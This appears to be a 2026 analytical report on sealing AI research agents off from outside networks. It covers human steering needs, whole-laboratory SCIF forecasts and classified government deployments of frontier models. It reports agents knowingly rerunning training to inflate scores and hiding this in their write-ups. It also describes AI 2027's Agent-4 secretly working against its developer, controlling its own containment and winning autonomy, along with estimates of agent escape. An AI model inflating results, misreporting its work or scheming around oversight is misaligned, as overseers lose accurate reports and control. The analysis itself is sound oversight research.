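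OpenAI researchers now take broken experiments to agents and ask colleagues for help less often. Several teams used to hold office hours for these problems, but attendance has fallen in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main internal support channels have also declined, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that has picked up the questions. Agents could give the same help inside a sealed site because the problems concern the company's own systems.

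The remaining steering might not take many people. Suppose agents at a sealed site complete 1,000 four-to-eight-hour tasks a day. If half of the tasks need one ten-minute intervention, that is 83 hours of work a day, or about ten people on eight-hour shifts. If those tasks needed five such interventions each, the site would need about 50 people. They would have to be good researchers who knew the projects, which makes them harder to find and clear than guards, but 50 is few compared with a frontier laboratory's staff.

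Delays in getting human help could do more harm than a shortage of staff. If staff come in once a day, an agent that gets stuck at a random moment waits 12 hours on average for help with a task that would have taken a person six hours. Meanwhile, it can only do work that doesn't depend on the answer. Comer and Young describe a data centre with minimal human presence on site, which would therefore suit today's research agents poorly unless cleared staff could help them remotely. Staffing the site around the clock would mostly solve the problem.

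### What agents did without help

Two experiments in 2026 tested how far AI agents would get without human steering. In one, Owen and Bye asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to find a new training method, giving each 3,000 GPU-hours and no internet access. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, analyse the results and decide when to give up. They had to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method developed by humans in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes.

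On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain. But it made training much slower, and some of the improvement came from tricks that the task didn't allow. After correcting for both, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15%. They found no improvement from Fable 5's method.

The agents' own write-ups made the results look better than this. Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs, knowing that this would falsely inflate their scores. Repeating runs inflates scores because training is noisy. If the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, the best of ten will on average be about 1.5 points above the method's true average. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

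Owen and Bye therefore had to check everything. A trustworthy agent could work alone for a month and hand over a page of findings. But if the findings might be inflated, someone has to go through the logs and perhaps repeat the runs, which reduces the time the agent saves.

In the other experiment, Kirgis and colleagues had agents work on the questions of two unpublished papers. The papers' authors scored one agent's attempt 2 out of 6 and the other's 1 out of 6, which Kirgis and colleagues call unambiguous rejections. One reviewer called it "a huge leap" for an agent to conclude that no useful signal existed after trying a few without success.

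The agents, running Claude Opus 4.8, began with sensible ideas close to the authors' own starting ideas, but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. One agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five hours. Both finished with more than half of their $3,000 budget for model use unspent, although their instructions encouraged them to use it.

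Each agent could send its draft to a second AI for review. This reviewer saw only the paper, and it never recommended acceptance. It found many of the faults that the human authors later considered most serious, but it listed them alongside a lot of minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the research.

The agents seem to have needed someone to tell them which objection was fatal and that they should start again. A PhD supervisor does this for a student in a weekly meeting, often in a few sentences. Kirgis and colleagues did not test whether such a remark would have saved either paper, and an agent that responds to an AI's criticism by adding caveats might respond to a person's criticism the same way.

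People intervened three times during the runs. They repaired a bug in the agents' software, gave the agents another 24 hours, and asked them to rewrite prose that nobody could follow. None of this helped with the research questions. But the agents had not managed to fix the bug themselves, and it could have ended the experiment at a site where nobody could step in.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading and might have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced nearly all the same failures, so they were not specific to one model. Before the experiment, Kirgis and colleagues asked collaborators for predictions. Nine of the 11 who answered this question expected the agents to get stuck in errors that they couldn't resolve, but the agents debugged their rented machines and ran hundreds of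 experiments. The experts were already too pessimistic about this ability when they made their predictions, and judgements about what agents cannot do without people go out of date quickly.

Newer results also suggest that models have limited originality. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) reports on 25 research challenges in which agents have 12 hours to develop their own experiments and measures of success. All five models tested fell below the target. Prime Intellect found no fundamentally new methods in its offline comparison of models on the NanoGPT speedrun, but the models differed greatly in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results. These differences suggest that this kind of judgement can improve.

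Choosing the question is harder still. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that picked its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers acceptable or borderline for a workshop, which is less selective than a main conference, and rated their novelty low. Nobody had checked these reviewers against human decisions, so their ratings may have been too high or too low. The one or two sentences that set the research area also shifted the kind of research that resulted. This finding is more useful for a sealed site, because steering can evidently have a large effect while using almost no bandwidth, and a courier could carry the instructions in on paper.

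### Why mathematics needs less contact

Agents have done much better on some famous problems in mathematics, such as the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In November, a research system from the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits the speedup quantum computers can achieve on certain kinds of problem. The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (2026) reports that the system found the proof on the third day of a run. Experts had failed to solve these problems for years, so the agents' trouble with AI research can't simply be a lack of intelligence or stamina.

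Much of the difference comes from how results are checked. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a program such as Lean verify every step. An agent with such a checker can try an argument, find out that it fails, and try another, thousands of times over, without asking anyone. An agent that wants to know whether a training method works has to use GPU-hours to get a noisy number, then judge whether the number means anything and whether the method would still help in a much larger model. A formal proof requires neither judgment, because the checker gives the same result every time and the proof's correctness doesn't depend on scale.

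People had also set much of the direction in advance. Somebody had stated the conjecture precisely, and other mathematicians had agreed it was worth proving. The agents never had to find an important question, the step that *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* identifies as the weak point of autonomous research.

Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement is the theorem they meant, and they are disappointed if nobody understands the proof. Clark describes the quantum result as an early example of mostly automated researchers producing results that people must then work to understand. In AI research, a developer can put a training trick straight into the next model without anyone understanding it. Contact between AI systems and people for the sake of understanding is therefore easier to skip in AI research than in mathematics, and skipping it is more dangerous.

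Some AI research does resemble mathematics. The NanoGPT speedrun, for example, has a fixed goal and an automatic score, and agents are good at it. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how much of frontier development depends on open-ended questions and how much on raising a predefined score. This is probably the most important unknown about steering. If most progress comes from raising predefined scores, agents could do most of the work in a sealed building with a short list of targets, and their poor results on open-ended research would matter much less. The targets would need careful design, though, because Sol and Fable 5 inflated their results on a task with a defined score.

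### Supervision and influence

Cutting an agent off from people makes it safer in one clear way, because a model that communicates with nobody can't deceive, flatter or pressure anybody. It therefore can't talk its keepers into letting it out, as Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom feared an oracle might. But isolation also removes the people who would notice if the agent were sabotaging an experiment or training a model nobody had asked for.

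A developer can ease this conflict by having one team steer the agent and another supervise it. The people who steer the agent have to answer its questions, which gives it a chance to learn what persuades them. Supervisors can read its logs without ever replying, so an agent that has won over the people steering it still has to get past people it has never spoken to. It could tailor its logs to the supervisors, but it would get no feedback on whether that was working.

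Automated monitors like OpenAI's can reduce the contact further, but someone has to respond to their alerts. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for ruling out a false alarm can only be met if staff are available at short notice. A strictly isolated site could pause itself automatically, but nobody would be there to decide whether to restart it. If the monitors raised one false alarm a day and staff opened the building once a month, the site would be paused nearly all the time. Making the monitors less sensitive would keep it running, but they would miss more real problems.

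The need for supervision is probably growing. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. In *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research*, Abdullahi (2026) reports Pachocki's view that no laboratory is yet good enough at aligning and monitoring its models to continue responsibly. A developer that took this seriously would be unlikely to remove the people watching its most capable research agents.

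People can make some decisions about the agents' work well without following every step. They can refuse to use a result they can't explain, order a second agent to repeat an experiment, or shut the site down, all of which require some contact with the site. A sceptic could reply that human supervision will soon be a formality, because ten people can't follow the work of thousands of agents that know more than they do, and a tired reviewer who approves everything adds little. This is a fair objection to relying on people alone, but it doesn't rule out leaving these decisions to them.

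However, Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* argues that companies have major incentives to take people out of the loop, because whoever automates AI research first could gain a decisive advantage. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu has said people will keep oversight of the process. That promise is easy to keep while agents still need people for the work itself, but it will be harder to keep once people only slow the agents down.

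### Whether agents will still need people in 2028

Agents seem to need human steering because of their current limits. They have already taken over much of the troubleshooting, they succeed more often at long tasks, and they can now do the engineering that experts expected to stop them. Their remaining weaknesses are in choosing questions, recognising dead ends and knowing when a result is good enough. Nothing in the evidence suggests that only people can do these things, though agents may learn them more slowly than engineering because the effects of a bad research decision can take months to appear.

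It is hard to say how soon that will happen. One common measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they take people. METR estimated 71 hours for GPT-5.6 Sol, with a plausible range of 13 to 11,400 hours, after discarding attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider this a robust measurement, and nobody could confidently extrapolate from it to 2028. METR judged from other evidence that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research.

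The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated about a 30% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its AI research thresholds by the end of 2027. A company might cross a threshold without reporting it, and OpenAI or Anthropic might get there first. Still, the estimate implies that Google's agents will more likely than not need a good deal of steering at the start of 2028. OpenAI has a more ambitious target of March 2028, but its stated aim is still a researcher that works "under human supervision".

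Some people expect the need for human collaboration to last longer. Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika argue in *Artificial symbiotic intelligence* (2026) that AGI may arrive through societies of agents whose collective abilities exceed those of any one model, and that people will have to learn to live within networks of agents and people. They point out that major transitions in the history of life have been highly social. But this is a weak reason to expect isolation to fail, because a society of agents can fit inside one building. Pachocki envisions "a whole research lab in a data center" in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026). If researchers benefit from arguing with each other, the agents could do most of the arguing among themselves.

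That leaves people to decide what the research is for and whether to accept the risks. A company's leaders won't hand these decisions to an agent just because it has become good enough to make them, since they depend on whose goals the research should serve. The decisions require very little contact between people and the agent, perhaps a few exchanges a week, but that contact can't fall to zero while people are in charge.

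If agents still need regular steering in 2028, a developer could isolate them only by isolating capable researchers with them, or by setting up secure links to offices in places where those researchers are willing to live. Either arrangement would slow hiring more than it would slow the agents. Strict isolation, without any contact with researchers, would cripple the research.

If agents no longer need people to steer them, a sealed site becomes easier to run, because a small crew could look after it and research would hardly suffer. Network isolation of research agents would then be more likely, and strict isolation would at least be workable for a few weeks at a time. But supervision would be almost the only reason left to have people there. A developer in a hurry could save time by cutting supervision, and outsiders would be least likely to find out at a sealed site.

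## Forecasts in which a whole laboratory is sealed

A developer can isolate research agents and still give them computing power, code and human colleagues by drawing the boundary around the whole laboratory. Several well-known forecasts and proposals involve some version of this. Sealing the laboratory answers most of the objections based on what agents need, but researchers would have to agree to work there, someone would have to prepare the site in time, and the code that trains the agents' successors would still be inside with them.

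### Facilities for classified work

The usual model is the Sensitive Compartmented Information Facility (SCIF), where US government staff handle highly classified material. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes buildings with thick concrete walls, some of them underground, with armed guards and computers disconnected from outside networks. In some zones, staff may not carry phones, USB drives, cameras or fitness trackers. Few people can enter more than one working area, which limits what a single spy could learn.

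New staff go through a background check that can take months or years. Investigators look into criminal records and finances, may interview friends and relatives, and give some applicants a polygraph. Monitoring continues for as long as a person works there. After Edward Snowden leaked secrets from the National Security Agency, the agency began treating every employee as a possible risk, and now requires two authorised people to approve sensitive actions. The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, which developed the first atomic bomb, was stricter. Its scientists lived on site, could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues, and had to report contact with anyone outside their normal circles.

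Visitors would need an escort under the SL5 draft, which makes it harder for a laboratory to have outsiders check its models. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone* suggests giving auditors a laptop that has a screen and keyboard but no usable ports and connects only to the company's research system. An academic could then study a frontier model without being able to copy a large file.

Almost all of these rules restrict people. An agent inside the laboratory could still use the company's chips and code and consult any cleared researcher, so the rules would affect its work much less than people's.

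### What the authors predict and what they recommend

In the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will have some form of AGI project, and that a few hundred core researchers will move to a secure location. The companies might remain private contractors, as Boeing is to the Department of Defense. This prediction is in the chapter *IV. The Project*, whose main claim Aschenbrenner calls "not normative, but descriptive". *Lock Down the Labs* recommends the security measures that Aschenbrenner thinks such work will need. They cover inference clusters as well as training clusters, because companies will want to run automated AI researchers on both.

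In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) tell a month-by-month story about a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. They wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they recommend neither of its two endings. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) provides the estimates behind the story's account of theft and escape.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) consists mostly of recommendations, but it leaves open whether the government should nationalise the laboratories, hire them or offer them incentives. Harris and Harris's company, Gladstone AI, spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how a government-backed project could work. The AI Frontiers article discusses what a national project would involve without arguing for one.

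| Text | Forecast or recommendation | Outside networks | Staff | Agents inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner | Forecast of a project, recommended security | No connection | All researchers in a SCIF, with constant monitoring and less freedom to leave | 100 million automate research; several people approve any code before it runs |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues, on OpenBrain | Forecast | Most links closed during 2027, some kept | San Francisco office, with clearances from mid-2027 | Hundreds of thousands do research and later run the company's cybersecurity |
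| Kokotajlo and colleagues, on DeepCent | Forecast | Air-gapped main site | Researchers move to homes and offices at the site | They speed up research, starting with a stolen model |
| Harris and Harris | Recommendation | Completely isolated network | Stronger defences against insiders | The project should assess control methods before choosing which abilities to develop |
| AI Frontiers | Neither, mainly | Servers with no outside connection | Intensive vetting, with the strictest rules for small groups | Not covered |

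In the best-known of these forecasts, the leading American laboratory, OpenBrain, is not sealed. It closes most of its external connections after China steals a model called Agent-2 in February 2027. But its data centres are spread across the country and have to exchange weights quickly during training, so it keeps the links between them and adds monitoring and encryption. In July it releases a smaller model to the public.

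In *AI 2027*, DeepCent air-gaps its main site, and it immediately puts the stolen Agent-2 to work on AI research, presumably there. If so, the first dangerous model to run in a sealed deployment in the scenario is a research agent, and it is a copy of one that had already been working in a connected laboratory.

Aschenbrenner's list is stricter, and its requirement that people approve code before it runs would be hard to combine with research by agents. Suppose 10,000 agents each write 50 new versions of a program a day, and two people each spend a minute approving every version. That takes about 16,700 hours of work a day, or nearly 2,100 people on eight-hour shifts, far more than a few hundred researchers could do. The laboratory would have to automate most approvals or, as in the SL5 draft, let agents run unreviewed code on machines kept away from the weights.

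### The authors' later revisions

The AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, has changed its estimates several times. FutureSearch, whose forecasters had expected slower progress, reports that three of the scenario's forecasters moved towards its position during 2025. Two of them, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, moved back in early 2026. The AI Futures Project published another timelines update in August.

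In July 2026, the group also published a recommendation, *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the United States and China agree in this scenario to prevent a runaway acceleration of AI research and verify each other's compliance, so that superintelligence arrives in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario as a best case, not a prediction, because it assumes America makes only good choices.

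This plan depends on verification, which a secret laboratory would not provide. Rodriguez and Cox report the argument that verification is feasible because about 99% of the computing power relevant to AI is in large data centres that countries could declare. A declared site could still be air-gapped, but foreign inspectors or their instruments would need some way to confirm what it was doing. A government that sealed a laboratory purely for secrecy would probably resist such checks, making an agreement harder to reach.

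### Forecasts and events to December 2026

Several of the forecast dates have not yet arrived, so some measures in the table are still pending.

| Forecast measure | Expected | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US government AGI project | Between late 2026 and 2028 | None by mid-2026; national laboratories formed partnerships with AI companies |
| Core researchers moved to a secure site | Between late 2026 and 2028 | OpenAI tightened access to its existing offices |
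| Air-gapped clusters for research | As part of that project | OpenAI had some air-gapped systems and had taken frontier training off the live internet |
| Security clearances for staff working on the best models | Mid-2027 | Not yet due |
| Best research model kept inside the company | January 2027 | Anthropic kept Model 2 internal; OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra |

*Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* found in mid-2026 that national-security involvement in AI was growing but there was no government project. The government had instead encouraged cooperation. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* describes how the 2025 AI Action Plan and a budget law formalised a push for the Department of Energy's laboratories to work with frontier companies. These partnerships bring the companies closer to institutions with long experience of classified work, but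 they do not seal off the companies' own research.

OpenAI's physical security now resembles a SCIF's in a few respects. Citing the Financial Times, Wilkins reports in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems* that the company has biometric access controls around its offices. OpenAI introduced the measures after saying that Chinese rivals had targeted it.

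The forecasts were less accurate about what would prompt isolation. Aschenbrenner thought the discovery of Chinese spies in the laboratories was fairly likely to be a major factor, and in *AI 2027* the turning point is a theft. But OpenAI and Anthropic cut off internet access in 2026 without a government order, mainly because of what their own agents had done. Isolation prompted by agents restricts staff less than isolation prompted by spies.

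### Would researchers accept the conditions?

Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, was skeptical of sealing off a whole laboratory. He told AI Frontiers that engineers asked to live in rural North Dakota would "go work at a startup [instead]". Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler raised a similar objection about moving to Iowa.

Aschenbrenner answers that the move "won't be so bad", because San Francisco's AI researchers already form a small community that works and socialises together, and those who go will feel a duty to serve. This might persuade people in a national emergency, but it is a weak argument for joining one company that has isolated itself while its rivals have not. Ball's objection also depends on researchers having somewhere else to go. If the government merged the leading laboratories, as Aschenbrenner expects, a researcher who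 refused to move could not easily do frontier work elsewhere.

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's report on weight security, answers that SL5 does not require a whole organisation to work in a SCIF. Most laboratory work does not need direct access to the full weights of a frontier model, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups. That makes staffing easier, but the boundary no longer encloses the whole laboratory, so researchers outside it would again have to exchange code and results with the agents inside.

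It also leaves the laboratory's ideas exposed. Dean estimates that a spy would need to take only about one kilobyte a month of the most important research insights, compared with two terabytes for the weights. Dean calls this a million times less data, but the figures imply a factor of two billion. A kilobyte is a few short paragraphs of text, which a person could easily memorise.

Aschenbrenner thinks a laboratory could protect such ideas because only dozens of people need to know the details of any one breakthrough. Trading firms already keep secrets that an employee could explain to a competitor in an hour. But those firms mainly guard against competitors, and a government can threaten a researcher's relatives.

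In *AI 2027*, the staffing problem largely disappears because agents become good enough to do much of the work. Dean forecasts that the number of OpenBrain employees with access to important secrets will fall from 2,000 in December 2026 to 300 in April 2027 and 100 by the end of that year. Most employees get clearances quickly. Some foreigners, people with suspect political views and people sympathetic to AI safety lose their access or their jobs, but the company can spare them.

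Real clearances would probably take longer than the two months the scenario allows. By one measure, nearly half of top-tier AI researchers come from China, according to AI Frontiers. Many of them might never be cleared. Removing safety sympathisers would also mean losing some of the people most likely to notice a dangerous agent.

In the scenario, OpenBrain can do without most of its researchers only after agents have taken over much of their work in a connected laboratory. Isolating the laboratory earlier, while agents still need regular steering, would require many more people to accept the conditions of isolation. On this forecast, whole-laboratory isolation comes too late for the first capable research agents, though it could still be in time for an automated AI researcher.

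### Could a large enough site be ready in time?

Dean assumes that a top-priority government effort would take about 12 months to raise weight protection from SL3 to SL5. If OpenAI meets its target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher, the effort would have to begin by March 2027, with the company already at SL3, to finish in time.

In a poll Dean ran at a workshop in November 2024, 15 of 27 security professionals disagreed that a government could bring a whole frontier effort to SL5 within six months, even if it made AI security its top defence priority and had more than $100 billion to spend. Six agreed. Seventeen thought that no company would achieve SL5 for its weights without legal pressure, or strong incentives and government help.

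Harris and Harris are more pessimistic about existing buildings. They want a new data centre with security designed in from the start, but they say some critical components are on back-order for years. Chinese companies make many of the electrical parts, and one Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small controllers that manage servers even when the main machine is off. A former intelligence official told them that the only guaranteed defence is to control the whole supply chain, starting with the mines. That would take years, so the owners of a site that opened by 2028 would have to accept some parts they could not fully trust.

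OpenBrain avoids waiting for a new building by closing high-bandwidth connections out of its existing data centres. According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, this fix is relatively quick, slows progress fairly little, and makes copying out a model of about ten terabytes take more than three months. For the copying to take that long, all the routes a thief could use would together have to carry less than about 1.3 megabytes a second. A laboratory could work within that limit if nearly all of the agents' work stayed inside. But the fix protects only the weights and leaves connections open, so it is not network isolation.

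Building everything in one place makes isolation easier, which is why DeepCent reaches this level of weight security a few months before OpenBrain. A single site is also easier to sabotage. At a $2 billion data centre that Harris and Harris visited, a former special forces operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could disable a key component. The centre's head of security thought repairs would take at least six months. An air gap would not stop such an attack, though a cheap addition to the building could block the simplest version. Aschenbrenner also wants physical defences like those of the most secure military bases.

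Harris and Harris suggest testing designs on one GPU or a group of eight before scaling them up. A small sealed site could therefore open soon, but the rest of the laboratory would not fit inside.

### Thieves outside and agents inside

A sealed laboratory would make it much harder to steal the weights but would do less to protect against spies. In another of Dean's polls, in January 2025, ten participants put the chance at 51% that a US government project with 200 top researchers would include at least one spy or coerced person, even if the project selected people to avoid this. If each researcher is equally and independently likely to be compromised, that implies a risk of about 0.36% per person. Cutting the group to 100 would reduce the chance that at least one is compromised to 30%.

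Dean's estimates also suggest how well the boundary would contain an agent. By December 2027, if OpenBrain's best model tried, it would have an 80% chance of taking over enough computing power to run unmonitored work, a 50% chance of taking full control of a cluster, and a 30% chance of copying itself out of the building. These figures already account for top-level weight security. For DeepCent's weaker model, Dean lowered the chance of escape from 50% to 10% because of such security.

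The numbers are rough guesses, based partly on the same ten-person poll, but their order makes sense. An outer wall does more to stop an agent from leaving than to stop it from taking over machines it already works on. The wall would therefore protect outsiders from an attack like the one on Hugging Face better than it would protect the laboratory. Dean adds that an agent inside is in a good position to notice flaws in the defences. By late 2027 in the scenario, it might also be writing most of the security code, which would let it leave openings for itself.

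In *AI 2027*, a model called Agent-4 does the kind of harm that an outer boundary cannot prevent. It secretly works against its developer, OpenBrain, but does not try to escape, because staying lets it design its successor. Kokotajlo and colleagues think an escape is possible but less likely, since somebody would probably notice it eventually. OpenBrain has also put Agent-4 in charge of cybersecurity, so Agent-4 guards the boundary that is supposed to contain it.

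When evidence of Agent-4's disloyalty appears, a committee of company and government representatives votes six to four to keep using it. Agent-4's successor later persuades the committee to give it more autonomy, so the agents gain influence over the outside world with the committee's permission.

Aschenbrenner accepts that isolation is not enough. In *IIIc. Superalignment*, another chapter of the series, an air-gapped cluster is "the first layer of defense" against a superintelligence that tries to escape. Further layers include removing knowledge of biology and chemistry from training and avoiding riskier training methods. The laboratory might also use as much computing power to monitor the agents as to run them. With a fixed number of chips, that would halve the agents' work, a much larger reduction than OpenAI's current monitoring causes. Aschenbrenner expects that a true superintelligence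 could get around almost any security scheme. He intends the layers to give researchers time to develop better alignment methods.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) proposes a control that would apply inside the boundary. A board of technical experts, with legal authority from Congress, would have to approve new training runs and any expansion of a system's permissions. A separate team would estimate the probability of catastrophe at each stage of development. If such a board had existed in *AI 2027*, Agent-4 would have needed its approval to take over cybersecurity. The board would still depend on evidence about the agents, and the agents might have produced some of that evidence.

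### What a scenario can show about probability

Writing a detailed scenario can show that a sequence of events is coherent and reveal obstacles that a general prediction would miss. In *AI 2027*, for example, OpenBrain cannot simply disconnect its data centres because they have to exchange weights. But each added detail makes the whole scenario less likely, even if readers find it more convincing.

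Participants in Dean's poll gave a 46.9% chance that the US government would discover a 2027 theft of frontier weights within a month. They gave a 32.8% chance that, if it learned that China had stolen a highly capable hacking model, it would intervene urgently to reach SL5 within six months. Multiplying the two gives about a 15% chance of that response, even if the theft happens. *AI 2027* uses a slower 12-month response, which is more plausible but still depends on the theft and its discovery.

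Dean's final estimates also depend on the rest of the scenario. Participants gave a 41.5% chance that one of the largest AI clusters would meet SL5 before 2028. Dean raised this estimate because AI progresses unusually fast in the scenario and the government becomes heavily involved. The higher figure is therefore unsuitable for readers who doubt either assumption.

The texts that describe similar facilities are connected, so they should not be counted as independent forecasts. Kokotajlo and colleagues link to *Lock Down the Labs*, and Harris and Harris discuss Aschenbrenner's argument at length. AI Frontiers interviewed the RAND report's lead author, and the others took their security levels from that report. Their agreement shows that people who worry about theft by states tend to favour the same remedy, but it is weaker evidence that a company or government will adopt it.

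Forecasts of this kind may also be more reliable on some subjects than others. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* judges the dated predictions in *Situational Awareness* more convincing on computing and energy than on political coalitions, whose decisions are harder to predict. It notes that commercial deals and looser export controls have diverged from the security response Aschenbrenner expected. Sealing a laboratory depends on that kind of political decision, so a forecaster who was right about the growth of data centres could still be wrong about who will seal them.

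The forecasts may also influence the decision they predict. Millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including US Vice President JD Vance. An official who found it convincing might seal a laboratory earlier, or try to prevent the race that makes sealing seem necessary. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discussed an open letter in which more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies supported the second approach. They asked the US government to back an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI development.

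## Other systems that could be first

Governments have kept computers on isolated networks for decades, and some of those computers now run frontier models. If any of these models is above a dangerous-capability threshold, the first isolated deployment may already have happened, in an office that does no AI research. Models that companies restrict for their skill at hacking or biology could also come first, as could systems in the secure inference centres that RAND recommends. Whether any of these systems counts as first depends on whether it is cut off from outside networks, whether its developer has placed the model above a threshold, whether it does real work, and when it first met all three conditions.

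### o3 at Los Alamos

The best-documented case is Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. OpenAI agreed to put o1 or another model from the same series on the machine (*Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories*, 2025). Venado spent its first year on open science, such as materials research, and moved to a classified network in 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) reports that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 by 28 August. NNSA (2025), the agency responsible for US nuclear weapons, mentions only "o-series" models in its parallel announcement.

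Researchers at Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, the three nuclear weapons laboratories, share the machine. They planned to use it to study how plutonium ages and to work on safeguards against biological threats, among other things. OpenAI said it would support the nuclear security work with a selective review of use cases and advice from its researchers with security clearances.

Venado is very probably cut off from outside networks. Los Alamos says only that Venado's network is classified, but CSIS says that classified nuclear weapons systems run on air-gapped, closed networks, and that the unclassified research environments around them are not sealed off.

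In the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, OpenAI judged that o3 did not reach its High threshold in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. Venado shows that a frontier model can help with scientific research in a sealed deployment, but o3 was not dangerous by its developer's standards. If Los Alamos has since replaced o3 with a more recent model, that model could be above a threshold.

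### Claude and ChatGPT on defence networks

Anthropic had models on classified networks even earlier. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (June 2025) describes custom models that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" were already using. Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025) cites a person familiar with the product who said the models could run in top secret environments. Anthropic did not say which of its public models they were based on or whether they had crossed a threshold.

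In *Amazon Bedrock is now available* (2025), AWS announced on 22 November 2025 that customers could use a later version, Claude Gov Sonnet 4.5, in a cloud region for secret work. AWS gave no threshold rating for this version either. But Anthropic had released the ordinary Sonnet 4.5 that September under protections it first adopted in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that a new model had reached its threshold for chemical and biological weapons. If the government version was about as capable, an above-threshold model was available on a classified cloud by late November. AWS named no users, so actual use could have begun later.

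The Defense Department used Claude in its Maven system, which helps to analyse intelligence and choose targets for air strikes, until a dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Emil Michael, a senior official, told reporters that the department had moved about 90% of its classified work to other suppliers by September 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes him as saying that Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Anthropic's models and found xAI's Grok faster than both.

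Michael did not name the versions. OpenAI has treated its leading models as High in biology since the summer of 2025, so a recent ChatGPT on Maven was probably above at least that threshold.

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the War Department, has signed agreements with eight companies to deploy more AI models on its classified networks. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) explains that these networks have two security levels, one for information up to secret and one for highly restricted data. The agreements show that the department intends to deploy the models, but do not establish that any particular model is in use.

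This evidence is weakest on isolation. A classified network is separate from the public internet, but it can still have guarded gateways to less secret networks. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) describes a cloud-only deployment in which OpenAI runs the safety software and updates its classifiers. OpenAI does not specify whether cleared staff carry those updates in by hand or the updates arrive over a link.

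By the summer of 2026, a model above a dangerous-capability threshold was more likely than not doing real work on an isolated government network. That would be before OpenAI started moving Astra into isolated test environments in August, and well before it rated any released model High for AI research. The model was probably doing intelligence analysis, and the threshold was probably the one for biology, an ability that an analyst summarising reports would hardly use.

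### Models restricted for hacking or biology

Companies rated models as dangerous in biology and cybersecurity before they rated any as dangerous in AI research, so those models had an earlier chance to be the first run in isolation. But companies usually restrict a model by choosing which customers can use it, and those customers reach it over the internet, so the model isn't isolated.

Anthropic's Mythos models are the main example. Through Project Glasswing, a cybersecurity consortium, about 200 organisations in 15 countries used Mythos to look for flaws in their own code. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* reports that in June 2026 Anthropic disabled commercial access within hours, although some American partners kept theirs. A company can disable access to a service it hosts, but it would need help from somebody inside to disable a copy on a customer's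 air-gapped machine. The newest version is also hosted, with "limited availability" on Amazon's commercial cloud, according to Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)*.

US intelligence agencies come closer to a sealed deployment. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in April that the National Security Agency (NSA) was using Mythos Preview, when only about 40 organisations had access. *Военные США думали, что избавились от Anthropic* (Antipov, 2026) relays New York Times reporting that by August the NSA had permission to use several versions experimentally. The agency was checking the security of US military networks and looking for weak points in the infrastructure of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

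None of these reports establishes where the model was running. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 in June after the White House imposed limits (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). This may mean that they were using a service hosted by Anthropic, but the NSA could also have switched off its own copy to comply with the limits.

The best evidence for isolation is an exercise in which intelligence agencies used Mythos to probe their own classified systems. *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the model found flaws within hours. The account comes from one unnamed official, who did not say that the model exploited them. The agencies called the exercise a test, but it tested their systems rather than the model, so it counts as real work by the model.

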